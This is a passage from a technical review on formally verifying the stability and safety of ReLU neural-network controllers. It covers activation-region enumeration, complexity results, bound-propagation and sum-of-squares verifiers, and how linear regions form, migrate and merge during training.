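2. Use linear programmes to remove the inequalities that follow from the others. Those that remain are the region's real walls.
3. Cross each wall by switching the neurons that change there, which gives the pattern of the region on the other side.
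4. Repeat for every new region until none is left.

The program only has to keep the on/off patterns in memory. It can stop as soon as it finds a region that violates the claim, whereas layer-by-layer methods give no usable result until they finish.

The region counts that Vincent and Schwager report are in line with the typical case, and depth did not push any of them above the single-layer formula. A random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons had 166 regions, while the formula gives 211 for 20 lines. A trained model of an oscillator, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, had 248 regions, compared with 821 for 40 lines. Chaining ten copies of this model to predict ten steps ahead gave 33,946 regions, compared with 80,201 for 400 lines.

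Computing which states reach a target set after those ten steps took 16 minutes on a 2013 laptop. The model is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse, so the states that lead into a connected set also form a connected set. This let the program ignore regions that didn't touch the part it had already found, so it explored only 2,735 regions and finished in one minute.

Vincent and Schwager's largest example is a taxiing aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. One network predicts the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, a second turns the image into a rudder angle, and a third predicts the next state. Together they form a closed loop with two state variables and 93,298 regions, which took 44 hours to list, or about 1.7 seconds per region. The loop has two stable resting points and one unstable one. For each stable point, Vincent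 and Schwager found a small invariant set inside a single region, then worked backwards for 51 steps to find the states that lead into it. The proof covers the three networks, so its value for a real aircraft depends on how accurately the first and third predict the camera images and the aircraft's motion.

One test used collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. The safety rule was that a network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. On two networks that violated the rule, the walk found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while three other exact methods took between 0.7 and 6.7 seconds. On two that satisfied it, the walk took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice as long as the fastest alternative. Walking through regions is especially useful for finding failures early, but proving safety still requires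 visiting every relevant region.

### How hard is the problem in theory?

A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would also give a fast algorithm for every problem in a large class of difficult problems. Most experts believe that no such algorithm exists. One problem in this class is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a set of conditions with three terms each. Ferlez and Shoukry cite an earlier proof that any 3-SAT problem can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network's outputs, with one input for each variable. The difficulty in that proof therefore comes from the number of inputs, which agrees with the region counts.

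Verifying stability seems even harder. According to *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, deciding whether a closed loop is stable is NP-hard in general, even if the network is a single neuron. A single ReLU neuron has only two regions, so if the result applies to ReLU controllers, the problem would be hard in general even with two regions.

The claim goes back to Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*. They study systems of the form

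x⁺ = (A₀ + v(c·x)A₁)x

where v is a fixed function of one number. If v is not constant and always lies between its limits at minus and plus infinity, deciding whether every start converges to zero is NP-hard. When v is a step function, the system has two linear laws, one on each side of a wall through the origin. When v is an S-shaped activation function, Blondel and Tsitsiklis describe the result as a recurrent neural network with a single nonlinearity.

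Neither case is a linear system with one ReLU neuron in the feedback. In the theorem, the neuron's output multiplies a matrix that acts on the whole state, while a controller's output is added to the state in a fixed direction. The proof also requires the neuron's function to have finite limits at both ends, and a ReLU grows without bound. The step-function case is closer, because a ReLU neuron without a bias also produces two linear laws. But a ReLU is continuous, so its two laws must agree on the wall, and their matrices differ only by a rank-one matrix. The 1997 construction uses pairs of matrices without this restriction, so its theorem does not settle whether the problem is NP-hard for one ReLU neuron, and the 2025 wording is broader than its source.

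To encode a 3-SAT puzzle with n variables and m conditions, Blondel and Tsitsiklis use n + 2 entries of the state as a rotating memory of plus and minus signs. At each step, the sign at the front selects one of two matrices, which multiplies the other (n + 1)(m + 1) entries. If the puzzle has a solution, some sequence of signs multiplies these entries by m in one full rotation. Otherwise the factor is at most m − 1. After suitable scaling, the system is stable exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A puzzle with 20 variables and 80 conditions needs a state with 1,723 entries, so the theorem doesn't imply that a cart whose state has four entries is hard to check.

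Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proves a stronger result for larger networks. No algorithm can decide, for every linear system with a ReLU network in the loop, whether the system is globally stable. The proof starts from systems of the form x⁺ = sat(Dx), where sat clips each entry to between −1 and 1. Earlier work had shown that their stability is undecidable. Since

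sat(z) = max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1) − 1

a ReLU network with two neurons per state can reproduce any such system.

Near the origin, however, Korda's systems are easy to analyze. The pre-activations at the origin are 1 and −1, so no boundary between regions passes through it, and the law in the region around it is x⁺ = Dx. Unless the spectral radius of D is exactly 1, its eigenvalues determine whether nearby states converge. No algorithm can decide in every case whether distant states converge.

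In the two-law systems of Blondel and Tsitsiklis, the boundary between the laws passes through the origin, so scaling the state by a positive factor just scales its trajectory. Stability near the origin is therefore equivalent to stability everywhere, and they note that deciding it is also NP-hard. A bias that keeps the boundaries away from the equilibrium enlarges the certified set and also makes local stability easy to check, even though global stability remains hard.

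### What verifiers could handle by late 2025

Worst-case theorems don't rule out good results on ordinary controllers. Two families of methods have advanced the furthest, and both avoid listing activation regions.

The first combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Instead of one interval per neuron, the program carries linear upper and lower bounds through the network. If the bounds over a set of states are too loose to settle the claim, it splits the set and tries again on each part. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, used this method to check controllers that they had trained together with a Lyapunov function:

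| System | States | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six two-state benchmarks | 2 | convergence to a small set around rest | 3 to 4 seconds each |
| Cart with pole | 4 | convergence to a small set around rest | 21 hours |
| Drone in a plane | 6 | forward invariance only | 58 hours |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | simulations only | no proof |

An older solver for nonlinear arithmetic, dReal, took between two minutes and eleven hours on the two-state systems and returned no answer for the cart. The newer method is a large improvement, but its running time still grew by a factor of about 20,000 from two states to four.

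Li and colleagues simulated the 12-state drone from more than a million starting points, and every run converged. But longer searches often found states where the Lyapunov function did not decrease. Such states rule out that function as a proof of stability, though they do not prove that the controller is unstable.

These times are for continuous-time systems, where the proof has to bound products that involve the slope of the Lyapunov network. Discrete-time conditions don't contain this slope and are easier to bound. The controllers also end in a smooth tanh function, so they have no linear regions.

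Larger networks hinder verification less than additional state variables do. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) check neural barrier functions, which prove that suitable control inputs can always keep the state in a safe set. They verified a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, while dReal ran out of time on the same task. A much smaller network, with two layers of 64 neurons, took 36 minutes because the program had to examine about three million cells of state space.

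Vertovec and colleagues also use smooth activation functions, so these cells don't correspond to activation regions. The program makes the cells smaller wherever the safety condition holds only narrowly. The amount of computation branch and bound needs therefore depends on how narrowly the condition holds. A controller with thousands of regions and a wide safety margin can take less computation to verify than one with fewer regions and a narrow margin.

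The second family uses sum-of-squares certificates. Each ReLU with pre-activation a and output h satisfies three polynomial conditions exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h(h − a) = 0

A solver then looks for a polynomial Lyapunov function whose decrease at each step can be written as a sum of squares plus terms that the conditions make non-negative. If it finds one, that proves stability for all regions at once. If it doesn't, the system may still be stable. Korda lets the Lyapunov function depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state, so the function can have a different shape in each region.

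Korda reports examples with up to 50 states, several hundred neurons and up to 30 layers, far more states than anyone has handled with branch and bound. But the systems were randomly generated and the networks had no biases, so the examples are little evidence of how the method would work on controllers trained for a difficult task. The undecidability theorem also implies that there is no formula for predicting how complicated the polynomials need to be.

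The amount of computation grows quickly with the degree of the polynomials. For n variables and polynomials of degree 2k, the solver uses a matrix with C(n + k, k) rows. With 100 variables, the matrix has 101 rows for degree two, 5,151 for degree four and 176,851 for degree six. Each neuron adds variables, although a solver can leave out many of the terms.

*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* studies a more typical trained controller, with two hidden layers of five neurons plus two neurons that limit the input. The controller imitates an MPC for an unstable system with two states. No controller can stabilise this system from every starting state, because the limited input is too weak once the second state reaches 2. The method enlarged a certified region of attraction over seven rounds, using polynomials of degree six.

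The same paper warns that a proof covering only a limited set of states can mislead. For the unstable system x⁺ = 2x, the function V(x) = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5 decreases at every step that starts between −0.5 and 0.5, because V has a peak at the origin and the state moves away from it. A decreasing function proves stability only if its minimum is at the equilibrium and one of its level sets keeps the state inside the region where the function decreases. Earlier versions of the method needed a second optimisation to check this.

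### Does a good verifier make a single region unnecessary?

For systems with two states, there is a strong case against restricting a controller to one region. A program can prove convergence across thousands of regions in seconds, and the proof can cover a much larger set of starting states than the one-region argument. In the one-neuron example, the certified ellipse left out many starting states that converge.

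The objection weakens as the number of states grows, because the one-region check stays cheap. For a linear system, first find a matrix P for which xᵀPx decreases under the equilibrium region's law, which takes one set of linear equations. If a neuron's pre-activation in that region is v·x + a, the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ γ touches its wall when

γ = a² / (vᵀP⁻¹v)

The smallest of these values over all neurons gives the largest ellipsoid of this shape that fits inside the region. For the one-neuron controller with its wall at x₁ = c, the formula gives 0.975c², the value found earlier. For a controller with 12 states and 1,000 neurons, a laptop can evaluate the 1,000 short formulas in well under a second. The certified set may be small, but the computation time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of states.

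The two approaches also prove different things. A Lyapunov certificate shows that the state converges, and sometimes how fast, but not the steady offset caused by a biased sensor or the response to a particular gust of wind. Each new question about the loop needs another proof, as does each retrained controller, although training penalties can make those proofs faster. Inside one region, the same matrix can be used to answer all these questions.

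Even proofs that cover many regions often rely on a separate argument near the resting point. Vincent and Schwager start from an invariant set inside a single region. Li and colleagues exclude a small set around the resting point, because their Lyapunov function isn't exactly zero there and small violations are unavoidable. They prove that the state enters this set and stays in it, but not that it comes to rest. For a ReLU controller, the one-region argument could fill this gap under the same conditions as in the drone benchmark. In a case like the 12-state drone, where the verifier produced no proof, a ReLU controller could at least have a certified set around hover.

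## When does training begin in a nearly linear regime, and what ends it?

A controller is easiest to check when it is affine over all the states of interest, and some ReLU networks compute nearly affine functions early in training. The one-matrix predictions hold only if a single formula u = Fx + g gives the network's output throughout the set that the data cover. A network may not meet this condition even if its error falls along the same curve as it would without the ReLUs, because boundaries between linear regions can still lie between its training points.

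Theorists also use "linear" to describe how a network's output depends on its weights. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, describe a "lazy" regime, in which a large network's weights move so little that this dependence is almost linear. As a function of the state, the output can still have as many kinks as it had at the random start. The results below mostly concern small starting weights, which have to grow a lot before the network does anything useful.

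### What a network without biases can express

The clearest results are for networks without biases. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, start with a single hidden layer and split each ReLU into two parts:

max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2

For a network with incoming weight vectors w and outgoing weights a, this gives

f(x) = ½ Σ a(w·x) + ½ Σ a|w·x|

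The first sum is linear. The second is an even function, so it has the same value at x and −x. An odd function satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), so its even part must be zero. Therefore, the only odd functions such a network can compute are linear.

Without its biases, the cart controller is the sum of a linear part, −0.25x₁ − 0.75x₂, and an even part, 0.25|x₁| − 0.25|x₂| + 0.5|x₁ + x₂|. The even part pushes the cart in the same direction whether the disturbance was to the left or the right, so the gains on the two sides differ.

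Many good controllers are odd functions, because the physical system and its limits are the same on both sides of rest. Linear feedback clipped to between −1 and 1 is odd but nonlinear, so no bias-free network with one hidden layer can reproduce it. Extra layers don't help, because without biases the linear regions are cones and the output along any ray grows in proportion to the distance from the origin.

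### Why symmetric data keep the network linear

Zhang and colleagues then prove that such a network learns exactly like a linear one if the data are symmetric. For every input x, the data must also contain −x, and the target must be odd. They analyse gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. Let e = y − f(x) be the error at an input with target y, let ⟨…⟩ be the average over the data, and let τ be the inverse of the learning rate. For the squared error, each neuron follows

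τ dw/dt = a⟨on(x)·e·x⟩

τ da/dt = ⟨on(x)·e·(w·x)⟩

where on(x) is 1 if the neuron is on at x and 0 otherwise.

With small starting weights the output is close to zero, so e is close to y. The product yx has the same value at x and −x, and each neuron is on for one input of each such pair. Whatever its orientation, the neuron therefore receives half of the full average β = ⟨yx⟩:

τ dw/dt = ½aβ, τ da/dt = ½β·w

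All neurons grow along the same line, at the rate ‖β‖/(2τ). Without the ReLUs, the rate would double to ‖β‖/τ. Neurons with positive a end up pointing along β, and those with negative a point the opposite way. If the two groups are equally strong, their kinks cancel by the identity max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, and the network is linear.

The theorem assumes that the weights have this arrangement from the start. The network then computes at time t exactly what the linear network computes at time t/2, and its weights are √2 times as large. In simulations that started from small random weights instead, the weights differed from the prediction by less than 0.3%.

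For a worked case, take an expert that applies u = −x, clipped to between −1 and 1. At the states −2, −1, 1 and 2 its inputs are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so ⟨yx⟩ = −1.5 and ⟨x²⟩ = 2.5. If the network computes u = −mx, the equations reduce to

τ dm/dt = m(1.5 − 2.5m)

The gain m rises along an S-shaped curve to 0.6. It takes 4.6τ to go from a thousandth of that value to half of it, compared with 2.3τ for the linear network. The trained controller applies −0.6 at state 1 and −1.2 at state 2, while the expert applies −1 at both. More neurons or more training would not improve the fit, but with biases, the network u = 1 + max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x + 1) fits the expert exactly.

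The finished bias-free controller computes −0.6x for every x, but all its neurons switch at x = 0, so a search for stable neurons over any interval around rest would find none. An engineer has to merge the cancelling neurons before either such a search or Karg and Lucia's procedure can detect that the controller is linear.

### What depth changes

With a second hidden layer, a bias-free network can compute odd functions that are not linear. Zhang and colleagues give the example

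g(x) = σ(σ(x₁) − σ(x₂)) − σ(σ(−x₁) − σ(−x₂))

The function equals 1 at (2, 1), −1 at (−2, −1), and 0 at (1, 2) and (−1, −2). A deep network trained on symmetric data can therefore learn a nonlinear solution if the target is nonlinear.

When the target is linear, their experiments still end in a linear network. The middle layers' weights split into two blocks of non-negative numbers, one for each side of the data, and all other entries are close to zero. Deeper neurons with such weights pass Dobler and Lemmerich's test for linear neurons, so only the first hidden layer's ReLUs have any effect. Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights keep this form once they have it, but it is only a conjecture that training reaches it.

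Bantzis and colleagues have a theorem about depth that doesn't require symmetric data. It describes the direction in which the weights of a deep bias-free network grow fastest as they leave zero. In that direction, the weight matrices of late layers are close to rank one, meaning that they pass on almost only one combination of their inputs, and their ReLUs remove little of the signal. For layer ℓ, the removed share of the squared pre-activations is at most

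8cℓ^(−1/2) / (1 − cℓ^(−1/2))

where c depends on the data and the loss. A share can't exceed 1 anyway, and for c = 1 the bound falls below 1 only after layer 81. It therefore provides no guarantee for a controller with two or three hidden layers. Bantzis and colleagues also construct a dataset for which the first weight matrix has rank two in the fastest direction, so early layers can be less simple than late ones.

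Their growth formulas also show how depth lengthens the initial wait. Once the weights have lined up with a growth direction, halving them all adds a fixed delay in a network with two weight matrices, roughly doubles the wait with three, and quadruples it with four. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an overview that covers this theory, says the early alignment of neurons in deeper ReLU networks is still largely an open problem.

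### Do biases make early learning more linear?

*Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* (2025) reports experiments on networks whose weights change substantially during training. Adding biases brought their learning curves closer to those of linear models. On nonlinear problems the match was temporary, and while it lasted the hidden layers also encoded the inputs in a way typical of linear networks. Biases also produced early linearity on image classification.

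This does not contradict the results for bias-free networks, because the settings differ. Zhang and colleagues prove a permanent equivalence for bias-free networks on symmetric data. The experiments with biases found a temporary resemblance on data that need not be symmetric, and on such data a bias-free network may have no linear phase.

Suppose the inputs −1 and 1 both have the target 1. A bias-free network can fit them only with a V-shaped function such as |x|, which has a kink at the origin. With an output bias, the constant function 1 fits without a kink. Training reaches it quickly because the output bias changes at full speed from the first step, while the neurons' small weights first have to grow.

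Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) report the same effect in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. They prove that, under a symmetry condition on the data, deep linear networks with biases learn the average target before their outputs depend much on the input. Convolutional image classifiers did the same in their experiments. A constant is an affine function, so this could explain part of the early linearity in ReLU networks, although the researchers did not test that possibility. The explanation would not apply to the clipped expert, whose average output is zero.

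Whether biases make early learning more linear depends on the data. On the clipped expert's data, they make it less linear. If all biases start at zero and train along with the weights, each neuron's bias tends towards two-thirds of the size of its weight. The walls of the two groups of neurons therefore move to −2/3 and 2/3 while the output is still tiny. Between these walls both groups are active, so the slope is twice what it is outside them.

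### How the linear phase ends

At the best affine fit to the data, the errors average to zero, and so do their products with the inputs. The gradient for a neuron that is on for every training input is made up of these two averages, so it is zero. The same holds in a deep network if every neuron is stable over the data. Gradient descent on the full dataset then stops at the best affine fit, even if a nonlinear function would fit much better.

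The network can leave the linear fit only if a boundary between its linear regions separates some training inputs from others. This can happen while the weights are still growing, because a first-layer boundary moves towards the origin when the weights grow faster than the bias. Training on small random batches can also push a boundary into the data, because the errors in a single batch don't average to zero.

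In the symmetric case, every wall between linear regions passes through the data, but the linear regime continues because the errors on each side remain uncorrelated with the inputs. Zhang and colleagues broke this symmetry in a classification task with six data points by moving one point from (1, 0) to (1, δ), where δ is small. The network first learned a nearly linear solution. Its loss then barely improved for a time roughly proportional to 1/δ before it found a nonlinear solution. The final decision boundaries lay close to the data points, so the solution was probably not robust.

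Noise in the targets doesn't necessarily end the linear phase. Zhang and colleagues cite parallel work in which the inputs were symmetric and the targets were a linear function plus random noise. Above a certain number of training examples, the network converged to the ordinary least-squares line instead of fitting the noise. They also cite work in which networks with biases performed linear regression on one-dimensional data because the biases stayed close to zero.

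### One plateau after another

On most datasets, the average that drives a neuron early in training depends on which examples activate it, so different neurons turn towards different directions, but only a few. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) describes this alignment quantitatively for networks with one hidden layer and small starting weights. Neurons that turn the same way act like a single neuron, so the network starts with few effective walls, but not necessarily none.

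In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2026), Zhang, Saxe and Latham explain how more walls appear. If one ReLU neuron's weights are a positive multiple of another's, including the bias and the outgoing weights, they stay proportional throughout training. The two neurons share a wall, and a narrower network could compute the same function. Training approaches the best solution available to that narrower network and slows down there. This solution is usually a saddle point, where most small changes to the weights don't reduce the loss, but a few do. Small differences between the neurons grow along those few directions until a group of proportional neurons splits or a new one forms. The loss then drops quickly to the next plateau.

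A controller with two state variables and one hidden layer has at most two linear regions if it has one effective wall, four if it has two, and seven if it has three, even if the layer has a thousand neurons. In practice, the neurons in a group are never exactly proportional, so their walls don't quite coincide. A program that counts activation patterns can therefore find many more regions than the function appears to have.

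The 2026 paper proves the results about shared walls for ReLU networks, but it derives the growth from one plateau to the next only for linear and quadratic units. Its evidence for ReLU networks is a simulation in which the first-layer weights lay along one ray during the middle plateau and along two at the end. Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus, and with large ones the stages generally disappear. Standard starting weights therefore may not produce a long phase with few walls. The paper cites studies that found step-like learning curves in reinforcement learning too, but its own theory covers only supervised learning.

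A controller can have a step-like loss curve during training without being affine. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a bias-free ReLU network on four points labelled in an XOR pattern, in which opposite corners share a label. The network learned a nonlinear function, but its loss curve overlapped with those of four linear networks, each trained on one of the points.

*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) derives the full training dynamics of ReLU networks on an adapted XOR task by matching each network to a gated linear network, in which switches select the linear pathways active for each input. The mathematics of linear networks then predicts how fast the network learns, but each setting of the switches still has its own affine function.

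### Do activation patterns settle early?

Even after region boundaries have moved in among the data points, verification would be easier if they stopped moving early, because an engineer could then study a nearly fixed map of regions while training finished. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) tested whether the boundaries do settle early, using 18 combinations of network and dataset. After every training batch, they recorded the average change in the weights and the share of neurons that had switched on or off for a fixed set of validation inputs.

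They smoothed both curves, rescaled each to run from about 0 to 1, and averaged each over the whole of training. The ratio of the weights' average to the patterns' average is above 1 if the patterns' changes die down more relative to their own peak. The mean ratio was 3.85, but it varied widely:

| Networks | Number of cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.71 to 1.23 |
| Convolutional | 7 | 1.12 to 3.6 |
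| Language transformers | 4 | 1.7 to 12 |
| Vision transformers | 3 | 7.2 to 11 |

Pérez-Corral and colleagues report a ratio that compares the total change in weights with the total change in patterns, each on its own rescaled curve. It doesn't measure time, so it doesn't support their statement that pattern changes fade three times earlier than weight changes. The ratio can also be high simply because the weights keep moving. In the GPT-2 case, which had the highest ratio, the weight changes averaged 0.97 on the rescaled curve, so they hardly declined. The learning rate was constant throughout, which tends to keep the updates large.

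Fully connected networks most resemble typical controllers, and their mean ratio was about 1.0. These four networks were classifiers with batch normalisation, so they are only indirect evidence about control. For now there is little reason to expect a controller's regions to settle well before its weights.

Pérez-Corral and colleagues also prove that, for almost all weights and inputs, a small enough weight change leaves an input's activation pattern the same. The proof doesn't establish how small the change must be, and for an input close to a wall it must be very small. A network whose patterns have settled can still have thousands of regions and keep adjusting the affine function on each. The number of regions could also still fall late in training, even if the patterns settle early.

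### Sudden loss of local linearity

Networks can also lose their linearity abruptly, long after the first phase of training. The best-known case is adversarial training, where a classifier trains on inputs altered to cause mistakes. The method of making these inputs that takes the least computation changes each input coordinate once, by the same fixed amount, in the direction that increases the loss. If a two-class network is affine over the box of allowed changes, this single step finds exactly the input in the box with the highest loss.

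With a wall inside the box, the step can miss it. Suppose the classifier's margin, which is positive for a correct answer, depends on a change x between −1 and 1 as

1 − 3x + 6·max(0, x − 0.5)

At x = 0 the margin falls as x increases, so the single step goes to x = 1, where the margin is again 1. The classifier is correct there, so the point adds little to the training loss. At x = 0.5, however, the margin is −0.5 and the classifier is wrong.

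In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) identified this kind of local nonlinearity as the main reason single-step training can fail. A network could lose its robustness to stronger, multi-step attacks within a single pass through the data. They found this failure even in a network with one convolutional layer, where a single filter could make the network highly nonlinear around its inputs. They prevented the failure by penalizing differences in direction between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random nearby point, but this slowed training.

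*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge et al., 2022) avoided the collapse with about a third of the computation that the gradient penalty needs. It added stronger random noise before the single step and stopped clipping the result back into the box. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jiménez et al., 2023) found a possible trigger. Adding features to the images that were easy to learn but not robust caused the collapse at much smaller perturbations, because the network learned to use these features as a shortcut.

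Local linearity in these studies means the gradient hardly changes within a small box around each image, but different images can still have entirely different gradients. A controller could pass the same test at every training state and still apply a different gain at each one, so the test can't show that one matrix describes the closed loop.

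## When do regions merge or disappear during training?

Training can also reduce the number of distinct regions over the inputs of interest, sometimes very quickly. A sharp fall in this number is called a region collapse. It can happen when walls move away from the training data and crowd together elsewhere, when the walls of several neurons rotate until they coincide, or when neurons stop switching on and off across the data.

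These changes affect a controller differently, even if they reduce the count of regions near the data by the same amount. A wall that has moved away from the training data still affects any state that strays from that data. When neurons share walls, the controller has fewer control laws across the whole state space. If neurons stop switching because they are always off, the controller may no longer respond to the state.

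### Counting walls near a data point

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimate how many walls pass close to a given input, which they call the local complexity. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose P random directions at right angles to each other, and move a distance r from the input both ways along each. This gives 2P corner points.
2. Run the corners through the first layer, and count the neurons that are on at some corners and off at others.
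3. Pass the first layer's outputs to the next layer, count again, and continue to the last hidden layer.

They mostly used 25 directions and r = 0.005, and averaged the counts over about 1,000 inputs. In the first layer, the count is exact for the body that the corners span, because a flat wall cuts the body only if there are corners on both sides of the wall. Walls from deeper layers can bend between the corners, so the count there is approximate. For a network trained on handwritten digits, exact region counts at 20 moments in training followed the same trend as the estimate.

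If P equals the number of inputs, a count of zero proves that the whole body lies in one activation region. No first-layer neuron switches anywhere between the corners, so the first layer is affine there, and the same argument then applies to each later layer. In the cart controller with its two extra neurons, s and t, all five neurons are on at the corners (±ρ, 0) and (0, ±ρ) for every ρ below 1. For any such ρ, four runs of the network prove that the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ ρ lies in one region. This check also settles neuron t, which interval bounds could not. A controller with 12 states needs 24 runs. For images with hundreds of pixels, 25 directions cover only a thin slice of the neighbourhood, and a zero count proves nothing about the rest.

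### Regions move to the decision boundary

In most of Humayun and colleagues' experiments, local complexity around the training data first fell, then rose until the network fitted its training examples, and then fell again. In a network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 images of digits for 100,000 steps, the second decline began after about 10,000 steps. Around the same time, the network started to resist adversarial examples, long after it had learned to classify ordinary test images. Researchers call such a late improvement grokking.

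Local complexity also fell at random points of the input space, so the walls had to be gathering somewhere the measurements missed. Humayun and colleagues computed the exact regions on two-dimensional slices through three training images and found that the walls had gathered around the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. They named this process region migration.

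For a network whose starting weights they had enlarged eightfold, they counted the regions in four areas of equal size at step 95,381:

| Location | Regions |
|---|---|
| Near the decision boundary | 123,156 and 88,362 |
| Away from it | 33,273 and 32,018 |

The density near the boundary was about three times as high. All four counts come from the same moment, so they show where the regions were but not that they had moved. The evidence for movement is the falling curves and the slices from successive steps. Even the sparser areas contained more than 32,000 regions each, so none was close to being a single region.

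Nobody has a full explanation for the migration. A classifier's output has to change steeply at the decision boundary and can be flat elsewhere, so kinks are most useful there, but this doesn't explain why the walls arrive so late. Larger batches, wider or deeper networks and more data with correct labels made the migration happen earlier, and random labels delayed it. Batch normalisation, which pulls the walls towards the data, weakened the migration. When Humayun and colleagues trained a network with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet collection of photographs, local complexity kept rising.

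None of these networks was a controller. A classifier benefits from a flat output around each training image because small changes to the image then don't change its answer, but a controller with a flat output has zero gain. For a controller, the counterpart to the decision boundary is probably any place where the desired control law bends, such as where the control input reaches its limit. In a small regression example consistent with this, the target was curved where x₁ was negative and zero elsewhere, and the trained network had far more walls between regions in the curved half.

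### What weight decay does to the count

Weight decay is a training penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, with a strength λ. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, derive a bound that links it to the density of walls. They also use the name "local complexity", but for a different quantity. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, compute the expected density of walls at each input, and average over the data. For one hidden layer this gives

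LC = ⟨Σ ‖w‖ / (σ√(2π)) · exp(−(w·x + b)² / (2σ²))⟩

where the sum runs over the neurons and ⟨…⟩ is the average over the data. A neuron contributes most where its pre-activation is close to zero, and never more than ‖w‖/(σ√(2π)). Small weights therefore mean low local complexity. In deeper layers, the gradient of the pre-activation takes the place of w. Its length is at most the product of the sizes of the weight matrices that lead to the neuron. If ‖θ‖ is the root of the sum of all squared parameters and L is the number of weight matrices, then for large ‖θ‖

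LC ≤ C‖θ‖ᴸ

where C depends on σ and on the network's width and depth. The last step uses a result by Lyu and co-workers on how large the weights become late in training, namely in proportion to (log 1/λ)^(1/L). Raising this to the power L gives

LC ≤ C′ log(1/λ)

This bound relies on a result about the size of the weights that applies to classifiers that already fit their training data. The proof of that result also requires a smooth network, and ReLU networks are not smooth, so Patel and Montúfar present their corollary as informal. The bound grows logarithmically as λ shrinks, so reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles it. In Patel and Montúfar's experiments on digits, the bounding quantity accounted for about 70% of the variation in final local complexity, though Humayun and colleagues found mixed effects of weight decay.

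On the way to this result, the paper states a more general inequality that is wrong. It replaces the network's actual weights with the smallest weights that can compute the same function. For a single neuron with incoming weight 1, outgoing weight 0.01 and no bias, and inputs very close to its wall, the left side is 1 but the right side is only 0.02, because two weights of 0.1 compute the same function. The logarithmic bound uses the actual weights and still holds, with a different constant.

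Halving a neuron's incoming weights and bias leaves its wall in place but halves its contribution to LC there, so weight decay can lower LC without moving any walls. An engineer who wants to know how much room a controller has around its resting state should therefore compute the distances to the walls directly.

### Neurons that share a wall

With small starting weights, neurons can line up at the very beginning of training. Weight decay can line them up at the end too, and a network with one hidden layer shows why. When training has come to rest, the pull of weight decay on each neuron balances the pull of the data. For the squared error e = y − f(x), a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a then satisfies

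λ(w, b) = a⟨on(x)·e·(x, 1)⟩

The average on the right depends only on which training inputs the neuron is on for. If two neurons are on for the same training inputs, one neuron's weights and bias must therefore be a multiple of the other's, so the two share a wall, unless their weights and biases have shrunk to zero. The number of walls therefore can't exceed the number of ways a flat wall can divide the training inputs, however many neurons the network has.

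This calculation describes a resting point but doesn't prove that training reaches one. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, analyse the training process itself. They consider stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from randomly chosen examples, with some extra random noise and weight decay. In the limit of infinite width and vanishing noise, the incoming weights and biases end up along at most

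2𝒫 − 1

directions, where 𝒫 is the number of ways in which a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups. The function is then affine on each cell between finitely many flat walls. No two directions have the same on/off pattern over the training inputs, and each is on for at least one of them.

The theorem allows at most 73 directions for nine points in a plane. Liang and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons on nine such points for two million steps, without extra noise. Afterwards, the neurons that hadn't shrunk to almost nothing formed groups in which the directions of any two neurons differed by at most 0.045 degrees.

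The proof requires one hidden layer, a smoothed ReLU that approaches the real one, and weight decay that doesn't fade to zero. It also assumes that the distribution of the weights converges as the noise vanishes. The bound, 2𝒫 − 1, is very large for ordinary training sets. With 1,000 training states of a system with four state variables, it can be about 83 billion, so the theorem guarantees a finite number of walls but not a small one.

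Liang and colleagues work out where the walls between regions can be when a network is trained on two inputs, x and −x, with opposite targets. This is the simplest case of imitating linear feedback. If the inputs lie at a distance D of at least 1 from the origin, any walls lie at distance 1/D from it. If D is below 1, any walls pass through the training inputs.

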